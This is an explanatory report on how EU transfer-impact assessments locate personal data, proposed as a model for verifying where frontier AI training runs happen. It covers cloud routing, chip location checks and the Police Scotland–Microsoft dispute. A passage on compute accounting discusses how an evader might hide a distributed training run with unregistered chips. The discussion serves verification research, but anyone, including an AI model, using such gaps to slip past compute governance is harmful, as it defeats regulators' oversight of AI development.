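# Data-transfer assessments as a model for verifying where large AI training runs take place

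## What does it mean to say where computing takes place?

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs data centers (large buildings full of servers, with heavy power supplies and cooling) and charges customers for the storage and computing they use. Companies keep payrolls, medical files and online stores on these machines, and some leading AI developers train their models on them.

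A new cloud customer usually picks a region, which is the geographic label under which a provider sells storage and computing from one or more data centers. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a region has at least three groups of data centers, many kilometers apart but all within 100 km of each other. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* listed 39 regions in mid-2026. Even an accurate label such as "Frankfurt" therefore does not tell the customer which building holds the machines, or possibly even which town. The customer also has no direct way to check the label. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, states that customers usually can't control or find out exactly where the machines are, though they may be able to specify a country, a state or a data center. The document attributes this to pooling, in which the provider assigns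 and reassigns the same equipment among many customers as demand shifts.

A determined customer can roughly check a machine's location remotely. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed network signals between rented machines and computers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply limits how far away the machine can be. With 30 vantage points, they could place a machine said to be in Sofia only to within a continent, and timing alone did not rule out Reykjavik. With 168 probes, they placed a rented Nvidia B200 chip within 44 km of the site its provider claimed. That is decent evidence of which city a machine is in, but few customers will go to the trouble.

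Where computing takes place often does not matter much, but it does when a law attaches duties to the location, and "where" can then mean several things.

### Recorded, processing and access location

Suppose an insurer in Lyon keeps its claims files with a cloud provider. The contract names Dublin, and the disks that hold the files are there. One night the insurer has an AI model summarize the files, and the provider sends the job to Frankfurt, where it has spare machines. The next morning a support engineer in Manila opens one of the files to trace a fault.

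Dublin is the recorded location, the place that a contract, console or register gives for data or computing. Frankfurt is the processing location of the summarizing job, the place where the machines doing the work are physically located. Manila is an access location, a place from which people or companies reach and use data or computing remotely. Nobody in the story has lied, but the contract correctly gives only the location of the disks and omits the other two.

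When a customer sets up an AI model in Microsoft's Foundry service, stored data stays in the geography the customer designated, but under the "Global" options Microsoft may process prompts and responses in any Azure region where the model runs. Customers who want more certainty about the location can choose a single region, or a "data zone" covering the United States or the European Union. In May 2026 the EU zone covered nine countries, including Switzerland, which is not an EU member, and Microsoft reserves the right to add regions without notice. Customers who restrict the location give up the Global options' earlier access to new models and higher starting capacity limits.

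Providers have even less control over access location. According to Microsoft's *Understand data sovereignty*, the company does not control or limit where customers or their users access stored data from. Under European law, this kind of access can count as much as storage. CNIL's *Transfer Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from the French data-protection authority, applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which restricts transfers of that data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Whether access counts as a transfer depends on who opens the data as well as where they are. If the engineer in Manila works for a company legally separate from the one that makes the file available, opening it is a transfer, just as storing it in Manila would be. If an employee of the insurer opens the same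 file on a business trip to Manila, there is no transfer. The overnight job in Frankfurt isn't a transfer either, since Frankfurt and Dublin are both inside the EEA.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A developer may announce that it trained a model in one place when the chips are in another and the people directing the work are in a third. This matters because US export rules now cover some remote use of chips.

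### What sets a training run apart

Training is the computation that turns a mass of data into a working AI model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models, using tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. For example, OpenAI said it trained its recent model GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company called the run its largest yet.

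In ordinary cloud work, a web shop's database may take up part of one server, share that server with other customers, and need more capacity at noon than at night. A frontier training run, by contrast, occupies a huge block of machines for a single developer for months. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to figures in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The research group Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects training times to stop growing at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

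The buildings that house this computing are hard to overlook. Epoch AI estimates that one site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it as the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A provider can't move 100,000 chips to another country without outsiders noticing, as it can with a database.

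Size does not determine who knows where computing takes place, though. OpenAI and Anthropic are cloud customers too, and rent nearly all the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. But a customer that takes over much of a site for months presumably knows where it is. The location of a training run is more likely to be unknown to a regulator, a foreign government or the public.

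### An assessment borrowed from data law

Data law already requires companies to find out where personal data goes. Before a company sends personal data outside the EEA under contractual or similar safeguards, it must prepare a transfer-impact assessment (TIA), which assesses whether the data will stay protected there. The exporter, the company that sends the data or makes it available, carries out the assessment. The importer, the separate company that receives the data, helps because it knows the local law and holds much of the information. No TIA is necessary if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate. CNIL's guide sets out six steps, from describing the transfer to reviewing it later. Its form for the description has separate boxes for remote access without downloading, remote access with downloading, and storage abroad.

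No authority can follow every flow of data, so the law makes the exporter trace the flow, including any onward transfers by the importer, and record the findings before the data leaves. Developers of frontier models and regulators could share the work of verifying where training takes place in a similar way. Before a run began, the developer would document which sites and whose chips it meant to use, and where the people controlling the chips would be. A regulator could later check the document against other evidence. This is a proposal, not an established practice.

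One reason to doubt the model is that a TIA is mostly about a country's law and official practice, and the exporter relies largely on paperwork to identify that country. CNIL suggests filling in the description from existing internal records or the contract, or by asking the importer. That may be enough when the importer has no reason to hide the location. An agreement between rival states would need much stronger checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that work even against states determined to conceal violations.

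This report covers how European data law deals with the gap between recorded and actual location, and how its duties fared when regulators tested them. It also considers whether similar duties, combined with technical location checks and inspections, could establish where a developer trained a frontier model.

### Chip location, attribution and completeness

The second question needs some unpacking first. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model in Texas. To believe the statement, an outsider has to accept three separate claims:

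1. Chip location: a given chip was in Texas during the period in question.
2. Attribution: the run used that chip.
3. Completeness: no part of the run took place anywhere else.

Chip location is the kind of location for which verification technology is most advanced. A trusted server at a known place can send a chip a challenge, time the signed reply and calculate the greatest distance the signal could have traveled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips and reports that Nvidia is developing location verification on the same principle. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a low-tech alternative in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved.

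None of that shows what a chip was doing. A large data center can do many kinds of work, and even a frontier training run from a few years ago is now a small job for one. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 equaled about 1.7 million H100 chips. The company split its computing that year roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Much of the research share probably went to experiments, since experiments used more research computing than final training runs did in 2024. A perfect map of OpenAI's chips would therefore not show which of them had trained a particular model. Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips and checking what known chips are used for as separate goals.

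Completeness is even harder because it concerns every chip in the world that might have taken part. An investigator can establish chip location and attribution one chip at a time, but confirming any number of chips in Texas does not rule out that other chips in Norway or Malaysia also took part.

The question matters because training runs do not always fit in one building. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one machine), and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that these limits are pushing clusters of over 100,000 chips beyond single data centers and across regions.

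An investigator can establish that the known sites account for a whole training run only by comparing their computation with the run's total. A run that needs 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 10 million chip-days. If inspectors can attribute 8 million chip-days to machines in Texas, the missing 2 million equal the work of 20,000 chips somewhere for the whole period. If they can attribute all 10 million, nothing is left over for another site. But the total is an estimate, and probably rests on what the developer discloses. An error of 5 percent would hide 5,000 chips running for the full 100 days. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest group that could join others like it in a large covert run.

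An investigator can also examine the chips that supposedly took no part in the run. If a data center could have performed C operations in a given period, and verified jobs of other kinds account for W of them, then at most C − W operations could have gone to the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting, a term it takes from Baker and colleagues, and proposes it for developers who want to prove that they have not trained a model above a certain size. This method works only for data centers that the investigator knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks, accounting for the use of known AI data centers and showing that nobody is hiding data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

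How much room that leaves for cheating is disputed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a scattered run is less efficient than a concentrated one and so needs more chips, which makes it hard to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's stock. It says that verifying the location of a high enough share of chips would preclude distributed training. But it also acknowledges that newer training methods can mix different types of hardware, so an evader could supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones. A claim that no part of a run took place elsewhere therefore depends on accounting for the unregistered chips.

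The claim also depends on what counts as part of the run. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Those models also needed chips, and if some of them ran outside Texas, Astra's training took place wholly in Texas only if supervision doesn't count as part of training. Timing signals and inspections can't determine whether it should count. A rule about where training happens would have to say whether it covers such supervision, as well as the experiments before the main run and the further training after it.

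## How does a transfer-impact assessment work?

The duty to prepare a TIA grew out of a dispute over Facebook. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked the Irish data-protection authority to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to the United States, where he argued that the law did not protect it from government surveillance. The authority refused, because the European Commission had declared US protection adequate under a scheme called Safe Harbour. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down that declaration. Its second judgment, known as Schrems II, came on July 16, 2020. It struck down the successor scheme, Privacy Shield, and spelled out what companies must do when they rely on a contract to transfer data.

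The usual contract is a set of standard contractual clauses, written by the Commission, in which the importer promises to protect the data. The Court upheld the clauses but noted that they bind only the parties that sign them, not foreign intelligence agencies. The exporter must therefore check, case by case, whether the law of the destination country gives protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. If it doesn't, the exporter must add safeguards. If no safeguard would work, the exporter must suspend or end the transfer, and the regulator must do so if the exporter doesn't.

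The Court did not say which safeguards would be good enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EEA's national authorities coordinate their work, addressed this in *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools*, which sets out six steps for exporters to follow. The EDPB issued a draft four months after the judgment and the final version in June 2021. CNIL later turned the steps into a set of forms, finalized in January 2025, but exporters may use another method.

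### When no assessment is needed

Suppose the insurer in Lyon wants to move its claims files, which include medical reports, to a hosting company in Mumbai. The host uses another company in Manila for technical support at night. The insurer is the controller, because it decides what the files are for. The host is its processor, and the Manila company is a sub-processor. For the move to Mumbai, the insurer is also the exporter and the host is the importer.

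The insurer has to write a TIA, but it might have avoided one by choosing a supplier in a country whose data protection the Commission has found adequate. These findings, called adequacy decisions, remove the need for both special clauses and a TIA, but some cover only part of a country's economy. Canada's applies to private organizations that handle data in the course of commercial activity, and Japan's leaves out universities, broadcasters and political bodies, among others.

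The US decision, adopted by the Commission in July 2023, covers only organizations that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the decision by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier schemes. The insurer would not need a TIA to use a certified American host as long as the decision stands, but the EDPB (2021) expects exporters to keep checking that it is still in force.

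The duty to carry out a TIA could also shrink under a pending reform, the "Digital Omnibus" that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It would narrow the definition of personal data for companies that have no realistic means of identifying the people concerned. Data outside the definition needs no TIA, wherever it goes.

Article 49 of the GDPR contains further exceptions, called derogations, for cases such as sending a traveler's name to a hotel abroad. These also remove the need for a TIA, but the EDPB says they must remain exceptions, so the insurer could not use them to host all its files in India for years.

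Finally, the insurer needs no TIA when its own employees open the files from abroad, since that is not a transfer. It may need one when an employee of a Philippine subsidiary opens them, because companies in the same group count as separate entities. The rule depends on which company employs the person opening the files, not on where they are, so an exporter can comply fully and still have no record of some of the places from which people read its data.

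### The six steps

The insurer's first step is to map where the importer and its contractors may store or process the data, which it must know before any data leaves. The EDPB calls this a "map of destinations". The insurer's map includes at least India, where the host's machines are, and the Philippines, where the support staff work. The host has to tell the insurer about the support company in Manila, and that company has to tell the host about any contractors of its own. CNIL's form has a line for the importer's country and a yes-or-no question about onward transfers, with room for details, but no line for a city or data center. The country is enough for this purpose, because a national law on government access applies in Mumbai much as it does in Chennai.

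In step two the insurer chooses a legal tool for the transfer, in this case the standard clauses. It could also have used an approved code of conduct, a certification scheme or its own contract terms, and a group of companies can use binding corporate rules for transfers among its members. The insurer has to know the destination country at this point to check whether it is on the Commission's list of countries with adequate data protection.

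Step three, the assessment of foreign law, is usually the most laborious. The insurer has to work out what the Indian authorities can demand from the host and what they do in practice. The EDPB wants the insurer to consider whether they could access the data without the host's knowledge or through telecommunications companies along the route. CNIL's form has questions on whether the rules are clear and public, whether an independent body supervises the agencies, and whether a patient in France could obtain a remedy. The host should list the laws that apply to it and the demands it has received. A clean record helps, but the EDPB does not accept it as sufficient on its own. The insurer then repeats the assessment for the Philippines, noting that staff there only view the files.

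If the law as written is a problem, the insurer may still transfer its files without extra safeguards when it has no reason to believe that the authorities will apply that law to the files or to its host. It has to support this conclusion with a detailed report, which its legal representative should endorse.

Exporters find this step very hard. In *Public consultation on the practical guide* (2025), CNIL summarized 34 responses to a draft of its guide, mostly from data-protection officers, lawyers and other professionals. They complained that even companies with their own legal departments would probably have to pay for outside advice, and several named uncooperative importers as the main obstacle. Some wanted the authorities to assess foreign laws once for everyone. CNIL replied that only the Commission assesses whole countries, and that the rest depends on details of each transfer that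 only the parties know. It referred exporters to existing expert studies of six countries, including India. Respondents mainly suggested different wording for the description of the transfer, which includes location.

Step four is to find safeguards that make up for weaknesses in the law. If the insurer encrypts the files before uploading them and keeps the keys in Lyon, an authority that seizes the host's disks cannot read the files. The insurer then has to be sure where its keys are, but where the disks are matters much less. This is the only step that can protect data when the exporter is wrong about its location.

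Encryption only works as a safeguard if the host just stores the files. A cloud provider has to read them to search them or have an AI model summarize them, and the EDPB has found no technical measure that is effective in that case when local law gives the authorities excessive access. Respondents told CNIL that the recommended measures don't suit many cloud services. CNIL answered that an exporter without a suitable or affordable measure must not transfer the data.

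In step five the insurer puts the safeguards in place. CNIL provides an action plan for listing tasks, the people responsible and completion dates, with space for the opinions of the data-protection officer and the head of information security. Some changes to the standard clauses need a regulator's authorization. The insurer needs no new information about location, although somebody should confirm that the keys have stayed in Lyon.

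The last step is to review the assessment periodically, and CNIL gives every two years as an example. An earlier review may be necessary if Indian law changes, the host can no longer keep its promises, or the Commission issues a new decision. A new contractor in another country would also change the assessment, but the insurer depends on the host to report it.

### What the contract requires

The insurer and the host sign the current standard clauses, which appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). The text comes in four modules for different pairs of parties. Module Two, for a controller that sends data to a processor, applies here. These are the duties that bear on location:

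| Clause | Duty | What the insurer can learn about location |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and Annex I.B | Both parties describe the transfer, including the kinds of data, the purpose, the frequency and the retention period. | Nothing directly, as the annex has no entry for the place of processing. |
| 8.8 | The host discloses data to third parties only on the insurer's documented instructions, with further conditions for those outside the EEA. | Which other companies receive the data. |
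| 8.9(c) and (d) | The host allows audits by the insurer or an independent auditor, which may include inspections of its premises. | What the auditor finds in the buildings and the records. |
| 9(a) and Annex III | The host gets approval for each sub-processor, or announces changes to an agreed list in time for the insurer to object. | The sub-processors' names and, if they need individual approval, their addresses. |
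| 13(b) | The host answers the European regulator's enquiries and submits to its audits. | Whatever the regulator discovers and passes on. |
| 14(a) to (d) | Both parties warrant that they have no reason to believe local law prevents the host from complying, and document the assessment behind this. | The storage location, as one of the circumstances they considered. |
| 14(e) | The host gives notice if it has reason to believe that it has become subject to laws that conflict with the clauses. | A move abroad, if the host considers the new country's law a problem. |
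| 15.1 | The host reports government demands for the data, and any direct access by authorities that it becomes aware of. | Which country's authorities have taken an interest. |

Clause 14 makes the TIA a contractual requirement. The parties have to keep the assessment and show it to the regulator on request. Clause 14(b)(i) is the only provision that requires them to consider where the data is, and it mentions only the "storage location". They consider the support desk in Manila under other items on the same list, such as the number of companies involved and any planned onward transfers.

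The host must tell the insurer about government demands unless Indian law forbids it, in which case the host must try to have the ban waived and keep a record of its efforts. Under Clause 15.2, the host must also review whether each demand is lawful, and challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to think it isn't.

The clauses cover new recipients more thoroughly than new locations. Clause 8.8 defines an onward transfer as disclosure to a third party outside the EEA. If the Mumbai host moves the files to a data center it runs in Singapore, no third party is involved, so on a plain reading neither Clause 8.8 nor the requirement to approve sub-processors applies. Clause 14(e) requires the host to give notice only if it has reason to think that Singapore's law conflicts with the contract. The insurer would still be breaching its own duty to know where its data goes, perhaps without realizing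 it. It can rule out such moves by listing the permitted countries in its instructions, which Clause 8.1(a) requires the host to follow.

### Chains of sub-processors

The Manila company may have contractors of its own, and those contractors may have others. Denmark's data-protection authority asked the EDPB how far down such a chain a controller has to look. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 22/2024* (2024) that the controller has to look all the way down. However low the risk, the insurer should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, along with a description of what each one does. The host should volunteer this information and keep it up to date.

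As controller, the insurer should learn where a new sub-processor is located and where transfers will take place, including remote access, before that company starts work. The exporter maps these locations and transfers. If the insurer had hired a host in Paris, which then sent the files on to Mumbai, the Paris host would be the exporter and would write the TIA. The insurer would have to check the TIA and fill any gaps, and could not rely on a summary alone. According to CNIL, an exporting processor that provides only its conclusions, without concrete evidence, has not met its obligations.

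The insurer may rely on information from its processor and build on it if necessary. If the information seems incomplete or inaccurate, or raises questions, the insurer must ask for more or verify and correct it. It should also check more thoroughly when the processing poses a high risk to the people concerned, as processing medical reports may well do. The EDPB does not require controllers to collect every contract between a processor and its sub-processors, but they should ask for one when they have doubts, for instance after a data breach. The Board adds that contract terms alone cannot show that the parties have put the safeguards into practice.

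The weakness of this rule is that something has to prompt the doubt. The EDPB gives two examples of an incomplete map. In one, the map doesn't give a sub-processor's location, a gap that anyone reading it can see. In the other, the map omits remote access that is taking place. The insurer could notice that only if it already had another source of information, such as an access log or an engineer's account. A complete map that listed a wrong country would raise no questions.

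Ruth Boardman, a data-protection lawyer at Bird & Bird, wrote in a commentary for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that controllers rely very heavily on their processors' white papers and FAQs. She thinks that listing the whole chain of processors will be hard for every controller and probably infeasible for small and medium-sized ones, which often use online software that depends on a long chain of suppliers. The EDPB nevertheless holds controllers responsible even when they have difficulty controlling the choice of sub-processors, including when the controller is a public body dealing with a much larger supplier. Police Scotland was in that position when it asked Microsoft where its data would go.

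### The assessment takes the destination as given

In Clause 14(a) the insurer and the host vouch for the laws of "the third country of destination", but not that the files are stored there. Suppose the host runs short of space in Mumbai, stores its nightly backups at its own data center in Singapore and forgets to tell the insurer. The insurer's TIA may be right about every Indian statute, but it won't cover the authorities in Singapore who can seize the backups.

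The EDPB says a company that uses international cloud infrastructure has to assess whether its data will go to third countries, and which ones, unless the provider is established in the EEA and its contract clearly states that it will not process the data in third countries at all. This exception saves work and is sensible if the provider is honest, and a European regulator can at least act against a European provider that breaks its word. But the customer is then relying on the contract for the location of its data, without investigating it.

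Most of the other duties also produce statements, usually from the same source. The host supplies the facts for the map of destinations, the list of sub-processors and the storage location that the parties consider under Clause 14. If the host is mistaken about its backups, all three will repeat the error, so their agreement adds little to the insurer's confidence.

Written statements are still useful because they commit the host before the data leaves and give the insurer grounds for a claim if the statements turn out to be false. They also give a regulator something specific to check. TikTok, for example, told the Irish authority that it did not store European users' data in China, and later found that it had stored some there. To write a statement, the host also has to ask its own engineers where the files will be, and may discover the backups in Singapore that way.

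An audit under Clause 8.9, or by a regulator under Clause 13(b), can provide real evidence of location. An auditor in Mumbai can match the insurer's files to particular disks, read the logs and ask where the backups go. This is good evidence that the files are in Mumbai but much weaker evidence that they are nowhere else, because for that the auditor depends on the host's records. Training runs raise the same problem of completeness, but it is worse for data in one respect, since a file, unlike a chip, can be in two places at once.

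A reported government demand may also hint at where data is held. If the host reports that the Singapore police have asked for the insurer's files, the insurer has reason to ask whether the files are stored in Singapore. The demand does not prove that they are, since some countries can compel companies to hand over data that they keep abroad.

Audits could supply better evidence, but they are largely optional. Clause 8.9 requires the host to allow them at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of a breach, but the insurer decides whether to carry one out and may take the host's certifications into account instead. The EDPB expects controllers to keep verifying their processors' guarantees, with inspections where appropriate. Its Opinion 22/2024 describes only one kind of routine sampling, which checks that sub-processors' contracts contain the necessary obligations. An exporter can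 therefore complete all six steps, with a regulator's approval, without anyone having looked for the data.

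## Why can cloud customers not see where their data is processed?

Cloud customers depend on their providers to tell them where their data is, and much of the reason is technical. Providers copy data between sites and rely on staff in dozens of countries, and customers see almost none of this. Providers also withhold some of what they know, as Police Scotland found when it asked Microsoft where its data would go.

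### Machines the customer never sees

Most cloud customers rent virtual machines rather than physical ones. A virtual machine is software that imitates a computer, with its own processor, memory and disks. A program called a hypervisor runs many of them on one server and gives each a share of the hardware. If the insurer in Lyon checks what hardware its virtual machine has, it sees what the hypervisor reports. The provider can also move a running virtual machine to another server, usually nearby, and the insurer may notice only a brief pause.

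Providers copy stored files to a second site in case of a fire or power failure at the first. According to the Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2024/25-006* (2024), Microsoft told the authority, which oversees Police Scotland, that it could copy data this way between London and Cardiff but not outside the United Kingdom. Other services need copies much farther away. For example, Microsoft keeps a worldwide copy of the table that matches phone numbers to users of Teams, its calling and meeting software, so that calls connect quickly.

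To handle many simultaneous requests, providers use load balancing, which sends each request to a machine with spare capacity. The customer receives the result but usually doesn't learn which machine produced it. The route the data takes can also vary. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* says that European customers' traffic may occasionally leave Europe because the company varies its network paths to avoid delays and breakdowns.

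Some cloud services don't let the customer choose a region. Microsoft keeps a log of changes to its European data commitments. According to the log, the addresses, text and attachments of emails that European companies sent through Microsoft's business software Dynamics 365 passed, until August 2023, through a platform hosted only in the United States. The log also shows that a region's name can mislead. Microsoft had put some European customers' "Cloud PCs" (virtual desktop computers) in the UK, because it counted the UK as part of its EU deployment region. It planned to move them by the end of February 2024. In October 2024 it reported that it had been unable to move a small number "due to unknown issues".

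Customers are more likely to overlook telemetry, the automatic reports on how a service is running, because they tend to think of their data as the files they uploaded. These reports include which accounts are active and which errors have occurred. Microsoft replaces the names in them with codes and pools some of the reports worldwide, for instance to count the users affected by a fault or to calculate bills. It also gathers security logs, mainly in the United States. Microsoft has to compare records from different countries to notice that someone has logged in to the same account from two distant places within minutes, which suggests a stolen password.

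### AI requests that go where there is room

Inference, the use of a trained AI model to answer a request, gives providers a particularly good reason to move work around. It needs expensive chips, and demand for it has peaks. A typical request is also just a few pages of text, so it takes very little time to send abroad.

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, has a setting called flex routing. At times of peak demand, it may send requests from customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Switzerland and Norway, to the United States, Canada or Australia. Stored data remains in Europe, apart from limited coded data that Microsoft may keep elsewhere for security and operations. Flex routing is on by default for eligible customers who joined after March 25, 2026. Administrators can turn it off, but those who never open the setting may still believe that all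 requests are processed in Europe.

Amazon can send requests even farther. Customers of Bedrock, its service for using AI models, can choose a global option that lets any of its supported commercial regions handle a request. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* reports a saving of about 10 percent compared with staying within one geography. The logs stay in the region from which the customer sent the request. They can record where AWS handled it, so a customer who checks them may find out afterwards, but only from the provider's own record. When AWS checks whether the customer has permission to use the global option, it sets the requested region to "unspecified", so a company rule that blocks particular regions by name doesn't stop these requests.

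A customer's choice of model can also affect where their data is processed. Microsoft warns users of its Azure SRE Agent, an AI tool for keeping online systems running, that it may process their data in the United States if they select Anthropic's models. The agent uses OpenAI's models by default for European customers.

A provider can't reroute a frontier training run in this way. But a developer that rents other AI models through a service like Bedrock to help with the training may not know which countries that part of the work happens in.

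### Support from several continents

Large providers keep their services running day and night by passing work between offices in different time zones, a practice known as "follow the sun". An engineer who repairs the insurer's Dublin database may therefore be in India or the United States.

Microsoft describes this access as rare and tightly controlled. Automated tools make most repairs. An engineer who needs to see customer data gets temporary approval, works on a locked-down computer and keeps no lasting copy. Customers of many services can switch on Customer Lockbox, which generally requires their approval before an engineer opens their data. These controls reduce the risk of misuse, but Microsoft acknowledges that the access still counts as a transfer.

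Some of the people involved work for sub-processors. Microsoft publishes a list of these companies, but its entries can be very broad. The 2024 list gave "Worldwide" as the location of Akamai, which runs a content delivery network (servers that keep copies of online material close to users). The insurer can learn from this entry that Akamai may handle some of its data, but not where. Under the EDPB's Opinion 22/2024, controllers should know where every sub-processor is, but they can't find that out from a list like this.

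### What customers can test for themselves

The insurer could look up its server's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, in one of several online databases that match addresses to places. These databases rely heavily on registration records, which name the organization that holds a block of addresses and often give the location of its head office. But a company can register addresses in one country and use them in another. The databases also draw on lists that some providers publish of where they use their addresses, so a customer who looks up its server may only find the provider's claim again.

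Checking from inside the virtual machine doesn't help much either, because the customer can't independently observe the building from there. A program running on the machine can request the name of the region, but the provider supplies the answer. The clock's time zone is just a setting.

Timing is harder to fake. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used it to check where commercial VPN services had their servers. These services relay customers' internet traffic through a server in a country the customer chooses. Seven companies claimed to have servers in 222 countries and territories. The researchers timed signals sent through 2,269 of these servers to computers in known places, and subtracted the time the signals took to travel between their own machine and the VPN server. From the remaining time and the speed at which signals travel, they worked out where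 each server could be.

About a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. But the IP-address databases tended to match the companies' claims.

The regions cloud providers state are probably much more accurate than the locations VPN companies advertise. A VPN company can attract customers by advertising a server in a remote country, and few of them will check, whereas a large cloud provider that invented a region would risk lawsuits and losing major contracts. The study is better evidence against the databases, which repeated many false claims. Timing is also limited because it locates only the machine that answers. If the insurer had run such a test on its server in Dublin, it would have learned nothing about its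 backups, its telemetry or the engineer in Manila. Timing a signed reply from a chip has the same limit.

### What Police Scotland asked Microsoft

Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority (SPA) wanted to move their email, documents and meetings to Microsoft 365, the cloud version of Microsoft's office software. The files would include details of victims, witnesses and suspects. British law restricts sending police data abroad more tightly than sending most other data, and it makes both organizations responsible for the data as controllers.

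They had already questioned Microsoft about another project, a system for sharing digital evidence that runs on its Azure cloud. An email from the SPA's data-protection officer, which appears in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admits no guarantee of sovereignty for UK policing data*, says the company's lawyers told a meeting in April 2023 that data could leave the UK and that this was inherent in cloud computing. Microsoft later agreed to change parts of that project's contract. When the officer suggested making the changes for all customers, the company replied that no one else had asked. Microsoft told the magazine that it had made no contractual commitments that changed how Azure ran.

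In November 2023 Microsoft told the SPA that it would not store or process Azure customers' data outside their chosen area without their authorization. But customers give that authorization when they accept the standard data-processing agreement, and Microsoft said asking for consent case by case would be "impossible to operationalise". It offered to extend its promise about storage to processing, with exceptions for network paths, authorized remote access and services that aren't tied to a region. It made no such offer for Microsoft 365. By May 2024 it had told the SPA that it could not guarantee data sovereignty, which broadly means keeping data in one country and under that country's control.

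On October 7, 2024, Police Scotland sent Microsoft a list of questions about Microsoft 365. Emails that the Scottish Police Authority (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show how the company responded over the next eight months:

| What Police Scotland asked for | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|
| A map of where data travels for each application | Microsoft replied that processing may take place outside the UK and quoted its contract, which allows transfers to any country where it or its sub-processors operate. According to Police Scotland, it withheld diagrams for the content delivery network as "commercially sensitive". |
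| Whether Defender, a security product, operates from the UK | It stores the data in the UK and processes it in line with the contract. |
| Which sub-processors would handle police data, and where | Microsoft referred to its published list. It declined to say whether all the worldwide locations applied, and later explained that it could not narrow them down at that time. |
| The specific coded data that two sub-processors would receive | Microsoft declined at first, then described its coding methods in general terms. |
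| Copies of its contracts with sub-processors and its assessments of the transfers | Microsoft called them confidential and said the law did not require it to disclose them. In May 2025 it offered contract wording to confirm that it had carried out the assessments. |

When the police asked where Defender operated, Microsoft told them only where the product stored its data, which was typical of the exchange. The company's general position was that its contract protected the data wherever it went, and that it had published enough information for the police to do their own assessment. But an assessment of foreign law has to start from a list of countries, and the police couldn't get one that applied to them.

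In its April 2025 risk assessment, the SPA rated as high the risk that Microsoft would not supply the information needed to judge whether the project was lawful, and found no way to reduce that risk. Microsoft would not confirm whether it would process police data in any of the countries on its sub-processor list, which included China. The SPA wrote that it would probably have rejected a bid from any other company that refused to provide such information. It had obtained the equivalent documents from Axon, the supplier of the evidence-sharing system, and found that some of the contract clauses were unsigned or out of date. This is a good reason to ask for the documents themselves rather than accept an assurance that they exist.

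The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, was less alarmed. In May 2025 it replied that the SPA's assessment lacked the detail needed to judge whether the project would break the law, and that police forces may use cloud services that process data abroad if they have appropriate protections. It said that if the SPA could not identify which sub-processors Microsoft would use, the SPA should assume Microsoft would use every one on the list and plan its safeguards accordingly. This approach lets a customer proceed without knowing where its data will be processed, but requires it to assess many countries that the data may never reach.

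### 105 countries

Pages Microsoft had sent to Police Scotland suggested that the force's data might go to up to 34 countries. Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant who has long argued that British police use of Microsoft's cloud is unlawful, later found a much longer list on the same website. He told Computer Weekly (*Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight*) that he could find no link to the list in the site's index, and found it only by filtering a search by the word "personnel". From this list and other Microsoft documents, he counted 105 countries from which Microsoft's staff or contractors could remotely access Microsoft 365 data, and 148 sub-processors.

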